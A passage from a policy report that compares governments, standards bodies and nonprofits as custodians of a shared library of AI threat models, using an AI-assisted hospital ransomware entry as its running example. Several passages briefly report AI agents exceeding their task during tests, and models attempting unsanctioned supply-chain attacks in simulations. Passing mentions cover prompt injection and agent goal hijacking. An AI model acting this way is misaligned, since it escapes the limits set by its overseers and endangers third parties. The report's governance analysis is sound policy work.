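
The European Commission has taken a different approach from both institutes. Its AI Office has legal authority over developers of general-purpose models and has gone to outside specialists for some of the technical knowledge. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender, worth about €9 million and divided into six lots, for technical assistance on AI safety. Four lots each cover one of the four risks that the code of practice requires signatories to model, a fifth covers wider social risks, and the sixth pays for software to run tests on agents. The work includes risk modelling as well as building tests.

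This is probably the closest any government has come to paying for a library. If the contractor on cyber offence wrote a careful model of an attack on a hospital, the AI Office could use it when reading developers' reports, and signatories of the code would have to take it into account. But contractors working separately may define actors and evidence differently. Someone would have to make the results consistent and keep revising them after the contracts ended.

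*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a common hazard scale. A shared scale would make it easier to compare developers' results, but a hazard level, like a jailbreak rating, would mean little unless the raters also specified which attacker they assumed.

### State secrets

Governments can see intelligence that consortia, standards bodies and nonprofits normally can't. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to bring such information into tests for national security risks. AISI has an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to dispute for some threats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Outsiders can't tell from this warning which groups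 MI5 meant, how far they have got, or what they are finding difficult, all of which would belong in the actor and evidence fields of a pathogen entry.

It is less certain how much of this a testing institute receives. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that AISI's findings feed into its work with national security partners. That describes information going from AISI to the agencies, but a custodian mostly needs information from the agencies.

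CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations, so some other agency would probably have to write the classified tier of an American library. CAISSI wrote the October guidance on incidents with a centre at the National Security Agency, and anyone may share the document, which suggests that this kind of collaboration could work. However, agreeing on general advice is easier than agreeing on how much a public entry may reveal about a source.

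None of this matters very much for the hospital entry. Most of its evidence is public. Its weakest point is the step where AI helps, and intelligence agencies have no special advantage there. The best evidence on that step would come from testing the newest agents.

### Seventeen days without new models

A government institute can test the newest agents only if it is given access to them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

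The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

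Seventeen days is more than half of the 30 days that the American order envisages for a review. If AISI had been maintaining the hospital entry and worked to a similar timetable, it would have had less than two weeks to test the new agent before customers could buy it. No British law required the two companies to cooperate, so when a foreign government asked them to stop, AISI could not make them continue.

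Companies can withhold models for their own reasons too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the September episode was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Members of a consortium can test their own agents whenever they like, but they don't have to tell the consortium what they find.

A legal right of access would help AISI but wouldn't remove the problem. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling in the UK, but a developer might then delay its British release, and AISI would learn what the agent could do at the same time as everyone else.

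CAISSI is in a better position because the largest Western developers are American and the US government reviews their models first. Its agreements are voluntary, but a company that refused would be refusing the government that used export controls against Anthropic in June. The administration has also become more willing to demand information. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and those reports could prompt updates to the library.

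CAISI and AISI don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026, and the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together that summer. Being able to test Chinese models is an important advantage over the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese members. Testing open models also matters because no company can withdraw one from a gang that has downloaded it.

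AISI has also had to pause work for internal reasons. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents went beyond their task in an incident it disclosed in August, and could resume most testing by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Staff, ministers and other governments

Government salaries make it hard to keep people whom frontier developers would also like to hire. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The MPs' committee agrees that AISI depends on its access to talent and wants the government to protect that access. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director in December 2025, but by November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were signing as directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from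 AI Security Institute*. Changes like this are normal in the civil service. They would be more worrying if only one or two people understood the reasons behind an entry, so a government custodian would need to record those reasons.

Political turnover seems to have damaged the institutes' missions more than their testing. AISI has worked under Conservative and Labour governments and swapped "Safety" for "Security" in its name. It tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with the American institute in December 2024, under Biden, and the two were still testing together in July 2026, under Trump. If technical staff can keep working through changes like these, they could probably keep revising the hospital entry. Entries on politically awkward subjects would be more vulnerable. A minister who considered loss of control far-fetched could stop the custodian from working on it without having any pages deleted.

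Sharing the library among several governments would make it harder for one of them to do this. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union already exists. It completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members founded the network in 2024, so this took about two years. A library updated that slowly would be useless for coding agents.

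Giving the library to a government institute also means deciding which governments to include. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that these institutes suit international work because they have technical expertise, a government's standing, and the ability to bring people together. It considers limiting participation to the countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul, adding China to that group, or opening participation to the whole world. The institutes' existing network doesn't include China. After the paper was published, the American institute was instructed to pursue dominance of standards, which makes it harder to see the US as a neutral convener.

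The best reason to prefer a government is that somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. The hospital entry can include an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed because of a coding agent, but evidence alone can't settle how many cancelled operations are too many. The MPs' committee wants the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them, and its first complaint is that nobody has yet defined the harms and thresholds. A patient whose operation is cancelled can at least complain to an MP, but has no comparable way to reach the board of the Frontier Model Forum.

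A government institute might still be lenient with the companies it assesses. AISI has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models. So far, these ties don't seem to have stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings. On 28 September, while the White House was still asking OpenAI to withhold new models, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of the same kind. Both reports were embarrassing for the companies, though neither forced a company to delay a product.

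## Giving the library to a standards body

A formal technical standard can put more pressure on developers than AISI's reports do. Companies can usually ignore standards, but EU law gives a legal advantage to those that follow certain ones, and California requires large AI developers to explain how they use standards. But standards bodies are slow, and their procedure suits some parts of a library entry much better than others.

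### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Under their joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a national body, a committee or an approved partner organisation has to propose a new standard, so a company can't do it directly. The proposal then goes through a series of votes and consultations.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
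|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text | No fixed length |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment again | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and release the standard | Up to 6 weeks |

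A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and four or five of them must also promise to provide experts. The enquiry and approval votes need the same two-thirds majority, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Committees can skip the comment stage, and also the approval vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

With default timings, the votes and consultations alone take 38 weeks. Drafting and working through comments take much longer, so ISO has offered committees planning tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months from the approved proposal to publication. If a project hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, ISO and IEC cancel it, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. After publication the text usually stays fixed until a periodic review, which at ISO has traditionally come within five years.

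These rules would be awkward for the people writing the hospital entry. A specialist in extortion gangs could attend only two meetings as a guest before needing an appointment from a national body or a partner organisation.

European standards go through much the same steps at CEN and CENELEC, two linked organisations that bring together the national bodies of 34 countries. Their public enquiry normally lasts twelve weeks and their formal vote eight. The main difference is that CEN's members must adopt a finished standard as their own, which is optional for ISO's members. The European Commission can also ask CEN and CENELEC for "harmonised" standards, which translate the requirements of an EU law into technical specifications.

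### The late standards for the AI Act

The best test of this system on AI is the work of JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026, records that JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

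In 2024 the JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that committees were already struggling to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also blames the delay on limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the standards would be ready in 2026.

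CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that in October 2025 the organisations' technical boards asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. According to Smith, hundreds of experts had been arguing about working methods and who could take part, and a shortcut like this might understandably annoy people who had spent years on the drafts.

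The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, arrived the following summer. It still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the Commission's request. The other standards were still in development that month. The cybersecurity draft had reached its enquiry in May, more than eight months late, and DIN was collecting German comments on the risk management draft until 11 November. JTC 21 therefore looks very unlikely to publish the full set by the end of the year.

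In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act, partly because the standards were missing. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. A late shared library could also delay a regulator's rules if the regulator made the library a condition of enforcing them.

JTC 21 is an imperfect guide to how a standards body would handle the library. It had to write a family of standards for a new law, while the library's custodian could start with a single short one. But JTC 21's members were mostly trying to agree on procedures such as record keeping and human oversight, and it would probably be harder to agree on how much a coding agent helps a criminal gang.

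### What a standard adds in law

Companies have waited for these standards because of a rule called the presumption of conformity. The European Commission reviews a finished harmonised standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The law then presumes that a product that complies with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the product does not comply. The code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't create this presumption.

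Using a library entry could become almost a legal duty by this route. The AI Act extends the presumption to general-purpose models, although by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for them. Suppose it requested one on risk modelling, the committee required developers to test coding agents against the hospital entry, and the Commission cited the resulting standard. A developer could still use its own threat model but would have to persuade the AI Office that its method was good enough. Most companies' lawyers would presumably tell them to use the entry.

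The presumption would also protect a developer when the entry was out of date. For example, the cited test might give each team an agent that works for an hour at a time, when newer agents can explore a network for a week. A developer that ran the old test would still be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove that the test no longer sufficed. Revising the entry wouldn't fix this immediately, because the Official Journal cites a particular edition. EN 18286 was cited three months after it was adopted.

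California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates a weaker duty. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. They don't have to adopt any particular standard, but they must follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework said "we test our agents against the hospital entry", the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer didn't run those tests.

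SB 53 covers industry-consensus best practices as well as formal standards. An entry from the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly count as such a practice, so a library could acquire some legal weight in California without a standards body. The argument for using a standards body is much stronger in Europe.

### What existing standards cover

None of JTC 21's main standards on risk and security is a threat model of someone using a general-purpose model to attack other people. EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls an AI system over its life. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is closer. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes a process in which providers identify hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. A provider could use that process to think about an attack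 on a hospital, but it would have to identify the criminal gang, work out the steps of the attack and find the evidence itself.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, does deal with attackers. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers attempts to corrupt training data or pre-trained components, inputs that trick a model into making mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These are all attacks on the AI system, so the draft has the same limitation as NIST's guide and the Forum's information-sharing agreement. ISO/IEC's project 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, also treats the system as the target. JTC 21 plans a checklist of AI risks too, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, but a tester couldn't learn from a checklist whom to recruit.

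Standards bodies have done little on catastrophic misuse, but nobody asked JTC 21 to address it. The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including data quality, logging and human oversight, all for high-risk systems. A request on severe risks from general-purpose models might produce something more useful, but Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing those risks, so the committee's work would probably be slow and difficult.

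International standards may not fit European law. ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up a management system for AI, but the Commission decided that its goals and definitions didn't match the AI Act's and requested EN 18286 instead. A custodian that wanted both worldwide recognition and the presumption of conformity might need two standards, each approved by a different committee.

### Which parts of an entry to standardise

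A standard could adopt the seven fields of the hospital entry almost unchanged and require each entry to state its baseline, date its evidence and describe the actor by Zhang's six attributes. The committee could also set the review procedure, including how many reviewers must have had no part in the writing and how the custodian records dissent. None of this would need to change if a much better coding agent came out.

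The contents of the fields are less stable. Version 1.0 of the hospital entry rates the evidence on the AI step as weak until someone runs the test, so a single good experiment would make that rating out of date. A list of what current agents can do would probably be wrong before the enquiry closed. The profile of the gang should last longer, but it also depends on which tools criminals can buy.

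When a standard depends on a register, ISO and IEC can appoint a "registration authority" to keep it, so that the format stays stable while the contents change. For example, ISO 9362 sets the format of the codes that identify banks in international payments, and Swift, the banks' messaging network, registers the codes. A standard could likewise define the format of a library entry and leave another body to keep the entries. That body would need much stronger rules on review and appeals than Swift does, because a library entry could delay a company's product, which a bank code is unlikely to do.

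Keeping the entries elsewhere would also avoid exposing sensitive information. Committee drafts go to national bodies around the world, and anyone can buy the finished standard. Such wide distribution is fine for a list of fields but would be reckless for an entry on pathogens.

Having to pay for a standard is a nuisance even when the material is harmless. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of the draft prEN 18228 from €173.40. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a hospital's security team might not pay it just to find out whether a standard is relevant. ISO and IEC already give away some of their information technology standards, and in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release four harmonised standards because the public interest in reading the law outweighed the reasons for refusal. A custodian should still secure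 agreement on free access before handing over the library's text, since ISO and IEC own the copyright in the standards they publish.

### Whether consensus makes standards weak

A group that must reach consensus agrees more easily on a procedure than on a limit. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable. A standard on threat models would probably be a similar compromise. It might require developers to define "significant" uplift themselves.

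Consensus at ISO/IEC doesn't require unanimity, and "sustained opposition" from an important group isn't a veto. The committee's leaders must hear the objectors and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but may then go ahead. If a developer insisted that its agent gave the gang no more help than a hired consultant would, the objection could slow the committee down but might not stop it. The developer's allies could still defeat the text later if enough countries voted against it.

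Wide participation also makes the result easier to defend. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer group ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Members of the public can also comment during an enquiry without belonging to a national body. Neither is true of the Forum's reports. But outsiders may find it hard to see who shaped a draft before the enquiry, and companies supply many of the experts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are made.

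### Faster documents

The Commission accepts that the system is too slow. In October 2026 it proposed cutting the average time to set a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years would still be far too long for anything that describes a coding agent.

When the market needs something soon, an ISO/IEC committee can publish a working draft as a technical specification or a publicly available specification, without waiting for the full enquiry that a standard requires. Either would suit the first version of the entry format, because developers could try it and report problems before it became part of a full standard.

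These documents, however, don't carry the presumption of conformity, which is the main reason to choose a standards body. JTC 21's own technical report on how its standards fit together won't create that presumption either, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's October proposal might reduce this disadvantage, since it would let companies use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity.

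NIST is trying to save time at the start of the standards process. In 2025 it began a pilot of "zero drafts", in which it collects public comments, writes a fairly complete text, and gives it to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects were the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. ISO/IEC already asks anyone proposing a standard to supply a first working draft if possible, so a zero draft fits its procedure well.

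A zero draft could shorten the drafting stage considerably, but the 38 weeks of votes and consultations would remain. Some delegations might distrust a text from CAISSI's parent agency, given CAISSI's mission. This distrust would matter less for a list of fields than for a claim about which country's models are dangerous. Because NIST publishes its drafts, developers could start using the format while the committee was still voting on it.

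## Giving the library to an independent nonprofit

Security teams already rely on shared libraries run by a nonprofit. MITRE, an American research organisation that works mainly for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also operates CVE, the standard numbered list of publicly known software flaws. Both show how a nonprofit handles the daily work of maintaining a shared library, though neither is a library of AI threat models. CVE once came within a day of losing its funding.

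### How MITRE runs ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK divides attackers' behaviour into tactics (what they want at each stage of an attack) and techniques (how they get it). It links each technique to known groups, their software and past campaigns, and to ways of detecting or preventing it. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns, with 227 techniques for attacks on ordinary organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Someone writing the hospital entry could take most of the "steps" field from ATT&CK. Version 20 also includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and some techniques that involve AI, so ATT&CK has begun to record attackers like the hospital gang, but only after they have attacked someone.

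MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release every April and October, with small corrections in between. MITRE lists what it has added, changed or withdrawn in each release. Version 20 restored a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, in 2022. The AI library's custodian would also need to be able to restore retired entries, because one could matter again if a new kind of agent got past defences that had made earlier agents harmless.

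Outsiders can propose material for ATT&CK, but MITRE decides what goes in. It credits twelve people for their help with version 20, some of whom list no employer. In February 2026, MITRE set up a twelve-member advisory council that includes people from Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. MITRE (2026) calls the council independent, but it has no governing authority and two of its members work for MITRE. Another member is from HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals, and the Frontier Model Forum's board has no comparable member.

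ATLAS is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it has tactics, techniques and countermeasures, along with case studies. Since September 2025 it has also labelled each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, and higher labels cover realistic demonstrations and real attacks. These labels would suit the evidence field of a library entry, since they let a custodian include a danger that nobody has yet exploited and show how well established it is.

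ATLAS used to be updated irregularly, with gaps of up to seven months. It now has monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded research centre, did much of the recent work. Sixteen organisations, including five banks, worked with the centre on more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Microsoft was the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members to take part.

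The centre can also respond between releases. In February 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an AI agent that completes tasks without continuous supervision, and identified the techniques that attacks against it depend on. A custodian would have to do roughly this kind of investigation after an update trigger. The catalogue also grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 to 84 by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

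This record is better evidence of MITRE's competence than of its independence. A new technique in ATT&CK almost never delays anyone's product, so companies have little reason to dispute the wording, but they would have a strong incentive to challenge an entry that made their coding agent look dangerous. MITRE's two catalogues are also public, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle an entry on pathogens.

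### How CVE spreads the work

CVE has given security flaws shared numbers since 1999, so that a hospital, a software company and a government agency can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE runs the program under contract to CISA, the program's only federal sponsor. But more than 530 "numbering authorities" assign most of the numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). They include software companies, research groups and national agencies, each responsible for its own area. Organisations called roots recruit and supervise them, and top-level roots oversee the roots.

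A single team could hardly keep up with the volume. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that CVE had published more than 67,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-September, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Researchers using AI are finding flaws faster, and a new pilot lets selected AI companies number the flaws their own models find. The CVE board discussed how to handle duplicate findings and who should get the credit at its August meeting (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

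Spreading the work this widely has made the records uneven. CISA published a plan to improve them in September 2026, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP working group, complained that a large and growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a hospital's tools may be unable to check automatically whether the hospital has the flaw. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that the program could already measure much of its quality but doesn't publish the figures.

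A CVE number mostly identifies a flaw, so it is fairly safe to let a software company number the flaws in its own products. A library entry involves more judgment. If the company that sold the coding agent also wrote the hospital entry, it would be deciding how dangerous its own product was. A nonprofit could let developers draft entries, but it would have to keep the final decision.

### The funding scare of April 2025

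On 15 April 2025, a letter leaked in which Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned CVE's board that federal funding for CVE would run out the next day, CPO Magazine reported. The lapse would also have affected a related catalogue of common types of software weakness. Companies and governments around the world that had built their security tools around CVE had about a day to prepare for its possible shutdown.

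CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension lasted eleven months, until 16 March 2026. A CISA official later blamed a broad review of contracts and called the episode a brief delay in renewal. Services continued without interruption, but CISA was vague about what would happen after March.

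Members of CVE's board responded by launching the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they hoped would take over the program. In its launch statement of 16 April, the CVE Foundation (2025) promised to remove the "single point of failure". MITRE runs CVE through a federal research centre that only the US government can fund, so the foundation argued that a separate nonprofit was the practical way to let others share the cost. It registered as a charity in Washington state and appealed for donations.

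The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, preferred an agreement among governments. Its paper *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a Global Vulnerability Catalog that other countries would help fund, with more inclusive and transparent governance than CVE's.

Europe had two alternatives to CVE. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a vulnerability database, but the database uses CVE's numbers, so it would have been a poor replacement if CVE had stopped issuing them. GCVE is a separate scheme with its own numbering authorities. It is also developing a way for outsiders to attach corrections to a CVE record while keeping them separate from the official text (GCVE, 2026). A library of threat models could record dissent the same way. For example, the hospital's insurers could attach their objection to an entry without waiting for the custodian to agree.

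CISA did not intend to give up CVE. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* (September 2025), Andersen argued that private organisations would put shareholders ahead of national security, and that CISA, as America's cyber defence agency, should be the "neutral steward". The concern about shareholders is a reasonable objection to an industry consortium but a weak one to the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders. CISA's claim to neutrality is also hard to accept from outside the United States. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025) reported that CISA conceded many people wanted other sources of funding and was considering them.

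### Where CVE stands now

CVE avoided the second funding crisis that people had feared. In January 2026 its board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and CVE seems to have moved from competing for leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" asked its co-founder Pete Allor, who sits on CVE's board.

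However, the terms of the new contract are secret, even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see the contract, but MITRE refused, citing legal protections. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee openness, despite nonprofits' reputation for it. Anyone who gives the AI library to a nonprofit should require the nonprofit to publish its funding agreements from the start.

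Two Democratic members of Congress proposed putting CVE into law, with a 15-member board to set its policies. The House never voted on the proposal because the Rules Committee left it out of the amendments to the annual defence bill. Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose office helped oversee CVE, saw value in legal recognition but worried that rigid rules could make it harder to bring AI experts into the program's leadership. She was due to start another job in November, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

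Europe has meanwhile gained influence inside CVE. ENISA became a numbering authority in 2024 and a root in November 2025. *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois* (Bada, 2026) reports that by August 2026 ENISA supervised twenty organisations, eight of them taken over from MITRE. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that in early December 2026 it became the third top-level root, alongside CISA and MITRE (*全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限*, 2026). This makes CVE less American, but it doesn't by itself give the program a second source of funding.

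None of the rivals has replaced MITRE, most likely because so many tools and organisations depend on CVE numbers. Developers and regulators that had spent years citing a library of threat models would find it similarly hard to move, so the first custodian could keep the role much longer than anyone intends. A sensible precaution would be to publish the open entries under a licence that lets another body continue them, and to agree in advance who would receive the restricted ones.

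### Libraries that volunteers keep

Volunteers can run a library for much less money. OWASP, which keeps the open library of software threat models, also publishes a list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. It published the language-model list in 2023, revised it in November 2024, and added the agent list in December 2025. The language-model list starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The agent list includes an attacker taking over an agent's goal or misusing its tools.

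The lists are public and short enough for a busy software team to use. But they are mainly for companies protecting their own AI applications, so they would help a hospital that had installed an agent much more than a hospital that criminals were attacking with one. The first two editions of the language-model list also came out about fifteen months apart, which would be a long time to leave an entry on coding agents unchanged.

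PLOT4ai (2022) is a smaller project that offers more than 100 AI threats as cards, with a method for using them, under an open licence. The cards cover topics including privacy and security, and a team can go through them while designing a product. In January 2026, an index of open-source projects showed that PLOT4ai's public files had last changed in June 2025. Almost seven months without a change is acceptable for a free set of cards, many of which may still be accurate. But a custodian whose entries could delay a product launch would need people with a duty to answer objections, which volunteers can't promise to do.

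### Nonprofits that study severe AI risks

RAND, a large American research nonprofit, has produced the most widely recognised classification of attackers in this field. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts operations to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) into five categories by people, time, money and existing infrastructure. The middle category covers roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million. The top one covers about a thousand experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. The report also defines five security levels, each of which should probably stop an operation in the matching category.

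Google DeepMind's safety framework uses these levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities, although no law required this. A nonprofit wrote the levels clearly enough for a developer to cite them, which is much of what a library entry has to achieve.

RAND's categories would still fit the hospital entry poorly. The gang would fall somewhere below the middle category, but it doesn't want to steal a model, since it can buy access or download one. RAND also grades attackers on a single scale, which Zhang's six attributes were meant to avoid.

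METR has had even more influence on safety policies. It introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. But by December 2025, METR had found only twelve published policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and seven included commitments to run tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities. METR could persuade companies to adopt the idea, but it had no power over those that published a weak policy or none.

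SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. Its staff have the biological expertise needed for an entry on pathogens. Nonprofits also maintain safety tools, such as IBBIS's DNA screening software.

SaferAI may have come closest to writing part of the library. It scores developers' frameworks, and in late 2025 it also published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each model, SaferAI used ATT&CK to divide the attack into steps, then estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they strike, their chance of success and the damage. The result is close to the hospital entry with numbers added. The numbers are less reliable than they look because they come partly from language models standing in for human experts, but other researchers can see the assumptions and change them.

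| Nonprofit | Main sources of money | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | US government contracts, with philanthropic gifts for much of its AI work | Relied on interviews and research, not model tests, for its security levels |
| METR | Donations; it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations | Tests some models before release, when developers agree |
| SecureBio | Mostly philanthropic grants | Has tested some models before release for developers |
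| SaferAI | Grants and donations | Needed only published documents to score the frameworks |

All four are less independent than the label suggests. METR avoids one obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations, but it still needs developers to give it access. SecureBio needs the same cooperation, and the partly industry-funded AI Safety Fund supported its virology test. SaferAI's work on G42's framework raises a similar doubt about its independence.

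Philanthropic funding brings conflicts of interest too. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded both SecureBio and RAND's AI work. Its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that these ties have changed either organisation's findings, but a rival developer could reasonably raise them if one of the organisations judged the rival's agent dangerous but not Anthropic's.

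### Whether a nonprofit could hold the library

In a dispute with a developer over the hospital entry, a nonprofit would have some advantages over the other candidates. Unlike the Forum's board, its board need not include the developer's employees or competitors. It wouldn't answer to a minister who might want good relations with the company, and it wouldn't need two-thirds of the voting national bodies to agree. It could publish its reasoning within weeks, along with any dissent, so that other researchers could criticize the reasoning.

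A nonprofit custodian could also employ a specialist in a narrow subject, such as extortion gangs, for as long as the library needed one, without waiting for a government post or borrowing somebody from a developer's safety team. The four research nonprofits have much of the necessary expertise between them, though probably none has all of it.

The developer could still ignore the ruling. It could also stop giving the nonprofit early access to its agents, and the next version of the entry would then be based on models already on sale. A testing institute like AISI faces the same threat, but ministers can complain on its behalf and parliament could give it legal powers. Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests delay is more likely than open refusal.

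A nonprofit would be weakest on entries that depend on secret intelligence. RAND and MITRE work closely with the US government, so they are better placed than SecureBio or SaferAI to handle secrets. But those ties would also make it harder for them to be neutral custodians for Europe or China. A source told CSO Online that Europeans were reluctant to send technical data directly to a program funded by the US government, even though a nonprofit runs it.

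Funding is easier to fix. The custodian could take multi-year grants from several governments and foundations, cap the share that any of them provides, and keep a reserve large enough to run the library for a year. CVE had none of these protections in April 2025, when it could have stopped because one contract extension hadn't been signed. Developers could contribute through a compulsory fee, but a government would have to impose it because a nonprofit can't.

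Governments could supply some authority in the same way. If the AI Office endorsed the library, signatories of the EU's code would have to consider the hospital entry when modelling cyber risks, and the Office could ask any signatory that chose a different attacker to explain why. The nonprofit would still write the entry, but it would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Office.

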